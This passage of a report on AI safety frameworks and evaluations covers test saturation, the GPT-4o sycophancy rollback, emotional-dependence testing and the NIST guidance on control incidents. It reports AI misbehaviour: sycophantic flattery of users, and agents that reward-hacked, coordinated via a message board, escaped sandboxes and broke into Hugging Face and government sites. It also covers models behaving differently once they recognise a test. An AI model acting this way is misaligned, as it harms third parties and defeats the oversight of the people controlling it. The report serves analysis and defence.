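Being able to change a framework quickly therefore helps a company respond to a danger, but makes it harder for outsiders to rely on the company's promises. Regulation has begun to make these promises more reliable while still allowing changes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The fines make breaking a promise riskier, but may also encourage companies to promise less.

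### How well the frameworks look for unlisted dangers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best company on every criterion. Suppose one company scored 80% on audits and 0% on testing, and another scored 0% on audits and 40% on testing. If the two criteria had equal weight, the companies would average 40% and 20%, and the peer ceiling would be 60%.

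| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| All 65 criteria | 18% | 51% |

Most companies scored close to zero on identifying previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on dangers they have already named and describe no process, such as open-ended testing, for finding others. This is the most important result for this report's question, because being able to add a category within weeks helps a company little if nobody is looking for new dangers. Every company also scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept.

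These scores measure only what companies have written down, and companies may do more than that. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective and that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Their benchmark came from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this study, so the totals depend on one group's idea of a good framework. The near-zero scores are more reliable than the ranking because readers can check for themselves whether a document describes a search for unknown risks at all.

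OpenAI's first framework called its list of dangers "almost certainly not exhaustive" and made "seeking out unknown-unknowns" one of its five main elements. Staff were to follow new research and watch for misuse that might require another category. The second version does not include this among its main steps. It commits OpenAI to reviewing the tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant, but is less specific about who should look for new dangers and where.

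Collman and his co-authors, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare a developer to someone crossing a minefield, who has to avoid the mines they can detect, improve their detector, and allow for mines it misses. They think most frameworks attempt the first, a few contribute to the second, and hardly any deal with the third. They also find a contradiction in Anthropic's 2025 policy. The company committed to making a compelling case that it had left out no threat model with substantial risk, but it had left out persuasion because it did not understand that threat well enough.

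Their remedy is for companies to publish a numerical estimate of the total risk, including the risk from dangers nobody has thought of. This would be very hard to do well. Even the Good–Turing method, which estimates the chance of a new kind of surprise on the road, requires a log of earlier surprises from similar conditions, and no such log exists for catastrophes caused by AI. The authors accept that the number might be a guess, but reply that outsiders can at least criticise a published guess. The authors' example from the oil industry is more practical. Investigators of accidents and near misses there try to document each unexpected danger and plan how to deal with it.

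### What the frameworks could take from ISO

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management. It mainly uses ISO 31000, a general standard, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI.

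The companies' frameworks are more concrete than the general standards. They name particular dangers and thresholds, and some provide for incident reports and outside testing, which the standards rarely cover. But they often leave basic matters implicit, such as what counts as a risk, why a threshold is set where it is, and how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm.

OpenAI's thresholds illustrate the last problem. OpenAI rates a model High for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat. It rates a model High for self-improvement if the model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career assistant. The shared label suggests that the two are comparably dangerous, but the framework has no common scale of likelihood and severity for checking this.

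ISO's standards do require organisations to make such links and to check regularly whether their whole risk management system still works. But the standards are abstract, mostly predate general-purpose AI, and change slowly. Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to combine the two approaches. A company would have to explain how it looks for emerging risks, state what would trigger an update, and decide in advance how it might respond to a bad result.

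It seems sensible for the standard to regulate the process and leave the list of dangers to the companies. If the standard also contained the dangers and thresholds, every change to them would have to go through ISO's slow procedure.

### When a test can no longer rule anything out

A framework can list the right danger and still stop working because its tests become too easy, which testers call saturation. According to OpenAI's governance framework, some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. Saturation is therefore worse than a loss of precision, because once models score high on such a test, it can no longer help rule out that they have reached the threshold.

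Suppose a company has 100 hacking puzzles and believes that no model that solves fewer than 70 could attack a power station. A model that solves 40 is safely below that threshold. A year later, every new model solves at least 95. Some of them may be able to attack a power station and others not, but the puzzles can't show which, because they could only ever rule out the ability in models that score below 70.

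Scores on cyber tests rose very quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. At that rate, a model would have reached 100% about six weeks later. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach the High level, which is a cautious approach when models are nearing the maximum score. OpenAI reasoned the same way when it said it could not "rule out" critical ability in Astra. It placed the model at that level after more than three further weeks of evidence and evaluations.

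By July 2026 the problem was widespread. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater of the security company Armadin said that its AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. The company had concluded by late 2025 that those benchmarks were "totally saturated". Armadin has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a competing kind of testing, but Stanford's 2026 AI Index also warned that tests meant to last for years were saturating in months.

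The older tests set isolated tasks, such as a staged puzzle or a flaw that somebody had already fixed. Newer ones cover more of an attack. A benchmark that the testing laboratory Irregular released in June 2026 measures whether a model can run its own code on another machine, gain higher privileges there and reach a restricted network. Slater wants tests that also record how much effort and money an attack takes. Cost would be a useful measure because it can keep falling after the success rate has reached 100%. If one model breaks into a test network for $10,000 and another does it for $50, both get the same score, but far more criminals could afford to use the second.

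More realistic tests are also more dangerous to run. A convincing copy of a company's network gives a model more resources to use. Slater described agents that tried to escape from the test environment with whatever access keys they could find. Isolating the model completely is safer, but testers then learn less about what it would do on a real network.

The US government responded with the National Security Agency's secret benchmark, and federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a process for it. Secrecy stops scores from rising just because questions have leaked into training data. But scores also rise because models get better at hacking, and a sufficiently capable model will solve secret questions too. When scores on a public benchmark bunch together at the top, outsiders can see this and stop trusting them, but with a classified benchmark they have to rely on the agency to notice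 and write harder questions.

### Measuring how much a model helps

Another approach is to test people instead of the model. In an uplift trial, researchers give two groups of volunteers the same task. One group can use the model, while the other can use only ordinary tools such as a search engine. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results. This measure is closer to what many thresholds describe. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for instance, is about meaningful help to a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic ran such trials with novices when it evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risks.

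Suppose 40 novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a dangerous one, 20 with the model and 20 without it. If 12 succeed with the model and 5 without it, the uplift is 60% − 25% = 35 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 64 points, so the model might help novices very little or a great deal. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 26 to 44 points.

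Researchers can therefore get very different answers from small trials, and they have to decide how skilled the volunteers should be, how long they get, and what the comparison group may use. Agreed methods would make the results easier to compare. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first draft on such methods, SP 2400-801, on 24 November. It follows a draft on automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

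Uplift trials are slow and expensive, though, and the companies have been shifting toward automated tests. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI gave automated tests more weight because it was releasing models more often, and kept the slower studies as occasional checks. Automated tests are the most likely to saturate. Uplift trials also measure only how much a model helps a person, so they cannot measure the danger from an agent that breaks into a network on its own.

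## Sycophancy and emotional dependence on chatbots

Sycophancy is missing from AI companies' lists of severe dangers. In April 2025, OpenAI also did not test for it before updating the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The update flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI explained the failure twice, briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

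Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and thumbs-up ratings have the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64.

| Check before release | Result |
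|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly about malicious users; none tracked sycophancy |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it. But nobody had told the expert testers to look for it, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease, mainly because of the user trial, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

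The user trial was weak evidence that the model's answers were good for people. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings, so a good result mainly showed that the training had worked.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the older version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

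OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. Testers can report a problem before anyone has worked out how to measure it, so this promise may help more with new kinds of failure than any single test, provided managers listen to them.

### What researchers already knew

Ethan Perez and colleagues documented sycophancy in language models in 2022. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (October 2023) showed it in several AI assistants, and the researchers looked for a cause in the data used to train them. This data consists of pairs of answers, each labeled with the one a person preferred. The researchers described each pair by 23 features, such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected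 the choice. Other things being equal, people somewhat preferred answers that agreed with them.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) later narrowed this explanation. In three sets of preference data, the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where the user was right. How strongly human feedback encourages flattery therefore depends on the subject, how the people giving feedback were instructed, and whether the user's claim is true.

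Sycophancy was therefore already a known type of failure in April 2025. Academic researchers had tests for it, and OpenAI had done its own research on related problems, including emotional reliance. But OpenAI had not made any of this work part of its release process.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Many sycophancy tests score one answer at a time. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that he has discovered a secret code in the newspapers. He believes a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one, so he doubles the odds each time it agrees. His estimate rises to about 2% after one reply and 91% after ten. If the chatbot would have agreed with anything, he has learned nothing. Yet a tester who read any one of the ten replies might find it only a little too warm.

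*CoMPASS* (2026) cites a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues in which sustained sycophancy can drive even an ideally rational user into a delusional spiral. In that model, neither preventing false statements nor warning users about sycophancy was enough protection.

In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

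OpenAI tested most carefully for two kinds of danger, and these failures belonged to neither. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users, not on lonely people who want company. The Preparedness Framework is meant to identify models capable of catastrophe, but a model needs very little capability to agree with people. The harm comes from ordinary use by a very large number of people, a few of whom are vulnerable.

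### Deaths and lawsuits

In February 2024, a fourteen-year-old American boy who had used an AI companion died by suicide. His mother sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion, that October. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) states in its introduction that the companion cultivated dependency and ignored his suicidal thoughts. Its source is the complaint, and it later describes similar claims as allegations. The death and the lawsuit are established facts, but a complaint gives one side's account and can't establish that the chatbot caused the death.

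The parents of Adam Raine, another teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months and offered to help him write a note. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which makes such a failure more plausible but doesn't show that it happened in his case or that he would otherwise have lived.

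Journalists have also described adults who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. One such article, by Kashmir Hill, prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on sycophancy that July. Stories like these are good reasons to write a test, but they can't show how common the problem is.

### OpenAI's new release tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released on 7 August, gave the first published score for sycophancy. On a fixed set of messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the new default model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the release test scored answers in the same way, part of the improvement could come from the model learning to avoid answers that the grader penalized.

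On 27 October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*). The tests already covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI also estimated how often these subjects arise.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number among 500 million users |
|---|---|---|
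| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 |

The numbers in the last column are based on OpenAI's April figure for its user base. The categories overlap, so the rows can't be added. The shares are also uncertain because rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose that 7 in 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 16 people in 10,000, more than twice the true number, and about ten of those would be false alarms. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

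OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August version of the default model with the one released on 3 October. The share of acceptable answers rose from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance and from 27.3% to 92.6% for mental health. But OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score low.

Other measurements showed smaller gains. OpenAI estimated that poor responses in difficult mental health conversations fell by 65% in real use. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable answers about mental health and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. These figures have different baselines, but the clinicians' results suggest more room for improvement than a score of 97.6% does.

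The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which makes it hard to set a pass mark. If two clinicians each approved 70% of answers at random, they would agree on 58% by chance, so 75% agreement would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.4. Platformer points to a deeper disagreement about what a chatbot should do when a user has delusions or thoughts of self-harm. A hotline number is probably better than nothing, but the user can easily ignore it.

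### From prepared scripts to simulated users

OpenAI's first tests for these subjects used long conversations in which the earlier turns were prepared in advance. OpenAI explained in November 2025 that these turns often contained bad answers from past models, and that the test checked how the new model continued. This is a demanding test of whether a model can recover from a bad start, but it can't show whether the model would have got into that position by itself.

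By April 2026 OpenAI had added simulated users that respond to whatever the model writes and try to draw out bad answers. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the share of the model's messages that complied with OpenAI's policies.

| Subject | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 75.3% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 85.7% | 95.3% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
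| Self-harm | 90.4% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 93.7% |

The first three columns show rapid improvement, but the failure rate for self-harm rose from 2.3% with GPT-5.4 to 6.3% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't comment on the increase in its card. The scores are also based on single messages, although people have whole conversations. At 98.1% compliance, a conversation with 50 replies would have about a 62% chance of including at least one non-compliant reply if failures were independent. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower that chance but make those conversations worse. The share of conversations with any serious failure would be a more useful figure.

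Some warning signs are spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry safety information from one chat to the next. On GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses in such cases improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 10% to 15% or from 60% to 90%. The notes cover only acute dangers, so they don't address cases where someone slowly gives up their friends for a chatbot.

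### Tests from outside OpenAI

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source testing tool, in October 2025. It has one AI model converse with another and scores the conversations for behaviours including sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. Academic groups published more specialised tests in 2026.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) classed a comforting reply as unsafe if it also confirmed a delusion or helped the user do something harmful. In open-source models, 73–81% of comforting replies were unsafe when the user had delusions, compared with 28–38% in matched conversations with users who were only distressed. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because a user without delusions gives the model little to confirm.

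In the same study, models that kept accepting deluded users' premises for longer intervened less to keep those users safe (a correlation of −0.44). With distressed users, the correlation was weakly positive (+0.26). Hedging, which some researchers also count as sycophancy, was associated with more safety interventions in both groups, so a single score for sycophancy would hide these differences.

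Tests for sycophancy can also push developers to make chatbots too cold. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, argue that many existing tests count ordinary empathy as sycophancy. If a frightened user says that the neighbours are reading her thoughts, a chatbot can acknowledge her fear without agreeing about the neighbours. Their benchmark therefore scores truthfulness and support separately, across 500 scenarios in which a simulated user pushes back for ten turns. Leading models either drifted slowly into sycophancy or became cold and detached.

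*CoMPASS*, from November 2026, treats encouraging attachment as a separate failure from sycophancy and tests for it, because a model can agree with a false mathematical claim without encouraging attachment, or try to form a bond the user never asked for without saying anything false. A developer that tests only for sycophancy could therefore miss emotional dependence.

### State laws on companion chatbots

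New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires operators to remind users at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that the chatbot isn't human. California requires the same reminder at the same interval for users the operator knows are minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. California also requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027, and lets people injured by a violation sue.

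Neither law sets a test that a chatbot must pass. An operator could show the hotline number and the reminders on time while its chatbot told a lonely teenager that nobody else understood him. The Californian reports may eventually give researchers better data on how often crises occur, and people who write tests need that data.

### Whether heavy use causes distress

A four-week study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, published in March 2025, followed 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to use ChatGPT. The study is therefore good evidence about the effect of voice but much weaker evidence about the effect of heavy use.

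Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users are lonely before they start, and that half of these become heavy users, compared with a tenth of the other 800. Then 100 of the 180 heavy users are lonely (56%), but only 100 of the 820 light users (12%), even though the chatbot hasn't made anybody lonely. Both explanations could be true at once, if lonely people use chatbots more and then see less of their friends. An experiment that randomly limited some people's time would help separate the two explanations.

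This dispute matters a great deal for laws that would restrict how long people can use a chatbot, but less for release tests. A model that confirms a distressed person's delusions has failed whether or not it caused the distress, so developers don't need to settle the causal question before testing for this failure.

### Users who are not typical adults

Williams and Scurrell argue that developers test their systems against an unstated picture of a mentally typical adult. One of their examples is a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old in 2021 to touch a coin to a live plug. An adult would have ignored the advice. They propose judging risk by five characteristics of the user:

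- how well the person understands what the system is
- how easily they can stop using it
- whether they are still learning, or trying to keep, a skill that they hand over to it
- how much harm they could do by acting on its errors
- how likely it is to replace human company

Williams and Scurrell divide life into six stages and mark which of five characteristics raise the risk at each. Four do so after 65, more than at any other stage. Older people may understand the system less well and have fewer friends, but they still control their savings and medical decisions. Existing protections are mostly for children, and Williams and Scurrell find no tests designed for users whose understanding is declining.

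Of the 30 combinations of stage and characteristic, 15 count as raised risks. A developer could report how many of these it has tested, with a baseline and a threshold for action in each, and outsiders could see the gaps. This is a useful idea, but nobody has tested whether the scheme finds failures that ordinary tests miss, and its authors acknowledge that the five characteristics need validation. They also want simulated users to stand in for children and old people, but an AI model may not imitate a confused 80-year-old accurately.

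OpenAI has begun to fill the gap in tests for younger users. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports separate tests for users under 18 in six areas, including emotional reliance, and improvement over the previous model in all six. Protections for minors work only if the company knows or correctly guesses that the user is a minor.

### How long the tests took to arrive

For sycophancy, the count below starts with the October 2023 paper, so the delays are minimums. For emotional dependence, which has no such clear starting point, the count starts on 2 February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority restricted the companion app Replika because of risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people.

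| Milestone | Sycophancy | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | OpenAI's release process, May 2025: about 18 months | NIST's Generative AI Profile, July 2024: about 18 months |
| First score from OpenAI's own release tests | August 2025: about 22 months | October 2025: about 33 months |
| Required test in a public standard, with a measure or pass mark | None by December 2026: more than 37 months | None by December 2026: more than 46 months |

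OpenAI recognised emotional dependence two weeks after NIST did. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) noted that some early testers had used phrases such as "This is our last day together" with the model, and promised further study. OpenAI took more than 14 months to add the subject to its standard tests. Research on sycophancy had been available for a year and a half before the rollback, but OpenAI did not publish a sycophancy score until a little over three months after it. Public embarrassment, rather than the research, seems to have prompted OpenAI to publish the score.

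A company can also stop reporting a test that it adopted voluntarily. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* of April 2026 has sections on mental health, false statements and bias, but none on sycophancy. OpenAI may still have run the test, but outsiders could not compare the new model's score with the one from August 2025.

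## AI agents that caused harm during testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Uber's prototype had also caused harm during testing, when it killed a woman on a test drive. Nearly every standard described so far assumes that the test itself is safe and that harm begins when customers get the product. That assumption holds for a smartcard on a laboratory bench. It also holds for a flattering chatbot, which does its damage after release, so a company can prevent most of that damage by testing for flattery beforehand.

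### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI runs such tests in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. These sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could fetch software packages from an internal server that did. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report published with it.

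| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. Others find it and start leaving their own |
| 26 May | Agents use the server to reach the internet. Around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and advise that the test need not stop |
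| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the server. OpenAI takes it offline, blocks the routes it knows about and restarts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and build a new message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents find login details that Hugging Face users had exposed, and use them to get into the company's systems |
| 13–19 July | Agents gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters |
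| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert starts the investigation that uncovers all this |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories and read a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on the platform. OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

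Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published its account on 16 July. It knew by then that an AI agent was responsible, but neither it nor OpenAI knew whose. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have some exposed credentials revoked. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI disclosed its part the next day.

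### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI thinks the main cause was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The agents were looking for the answers to their test and guessed that Hugging Face might host them.

The test's design made this worse. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have no known solution. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task and a lot of computing time had no approved way to give up, so it tried riskier approaches.

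Most of the agents had worked out the hidden answer days earlier. They had also read in the public description of ExploitGym that the grader checks whether an agent found the answer by the intended method. They kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy this check, but OpenAI's version did not include it, so the attacks did not raise their scores.

The agents also influenced one another. One agent reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on a real company's system, but carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others read the message board, described the activity as unethical and declined to join in. A test of a single agent would not have shown either reaction.

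OpenAI had switched off several safeguards to measure the most its models could do, as it usually does in tests of ability, but this also made the test more dangerous. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. Testers therefore have to choose between a safer test and a more informative one, at least for safeguards that act on the model's behaviour.

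Monitoring doesn't involve this trade-off, because a monitor that only watches for trouble doesn't lower the score. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training, but it didn't do so in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from this investigation.

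An alert also has to prompt action. Staff received one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and correctly traced it to agents that were using the package server as a message board. They let the test continue, and the leaders who handled the crash a week later did not understand the significance of the message board. I find this harder to excuse than the missing monitors, because the information existed and nobody with the authority to stop the test understood it.

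In response, OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes, and it now monitors all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. It is training agents to report a broken task or stop, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them. It has also set clearer rules on who can halt a test and who can approve its restart. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. Because the attack had spread over a weekend, the company also changed its alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day.

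### Incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, described three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that it should have included. In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found the missing transcripts and a fourth case, which dated from January.

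After an earlier search found four cases, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious. The earliest known case had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic might have looked for it only because another company had a public accident.

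An outside partner had built the tests and connected them to the internet by mistake, so the agents in these cases did not have to break out of anything. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a different kind of case. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Better sandboxes would have helped OpenAI, but they would not help a tester who needs a live internet connection.

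On 9 October Anthropic reported milder cases from its evaluations and its internal use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token
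- using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and had seen someone matching the description. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This removes the immediate danger, but tests without live access will reveal less about how an agent behaves on real websites.

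Google and Meta have also reported escapes from test environments. Johnson (2026) writes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes may have occurred over the summer. Anthropic's four serious cases in 481 million transcripts suggest a much lower number, but the figures may not conflict, because a count that includes every shortened link would be far higher than one limited to break-ins.

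A model that recognises a test weakens the evidence the test gives, because testers want to know what the model does when it believes the consequences are real. If a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 95% of tests, testers will measure a rate of only 0.1%. Tests can also overstate how often a model would do harm in real use. In September 2026 Anthropic reran one of its incidents as a simulation with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model, but still at rates that concerned the company. They always did so after stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet. But the models in the original incidents had also been told that they were in a simulation, and a model that does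 harm when it believes it is in a simulation is dangerous whenever that belief is wrong.

### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October, NIST's centre CAISSI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published joint guidance on such events. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the guidance is aimed especially at unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, a description that fits the models at OpenAI well.

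NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. These limits may define the task or keep humans in charge, and they can be implicit, so breaking into another company can count even if the operator never prohibited it. An event can also count if no outside party is harmed. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

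NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident covers threats to a computer system or the information in it. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the threat rather than its target, though the same event can be both kinds of incident.

| Event | Control incident | Cybersecurity incident |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave a test and break into another company's servers | Yes | Yes |
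| A warehouse agent moves a robot arm that it had orders to leave alone | Yes | Not necessarily |
| An agent tries to leave its sandbox and fails | Near-miss, or an incident if the attempt is significant in itself | Possibly |
| A hidden instruction on a web page makes an agent send out private files | No | Yes |

The last row is prompt injection, which the agencies exclude because the agent is following an instruction, even though it comes from an attacker. They also exclude models with deliberately planted backdoors. The distinction is useful because a developer can reduce prompt injection by limiting how text from untrusted sources can affect the agent, but this won't restrain an agent that goes too far without being told to.

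The definition is less clear about instructions from other agents. It mentions only the operator and adversarial sources, and the agent that posted the go-ahead at OpenAI was neither an operator nor obviously an adversary. The sensible reading is that its message did not make the attack an instructed action, since otherwise a group of agents could cause almost any damage without it counting as a control incident. NSA (2026) also described control incidents more narrowly in its press release, as significant actions "with real-world impacts". By that description, the message board of May and June might not have counted, although it was the best early warning OpenAI had.

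### Five stages and ten practices

The guidance follows the usual order of incident management.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and protect the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit the damage and shut down unwanted activity |
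| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly |

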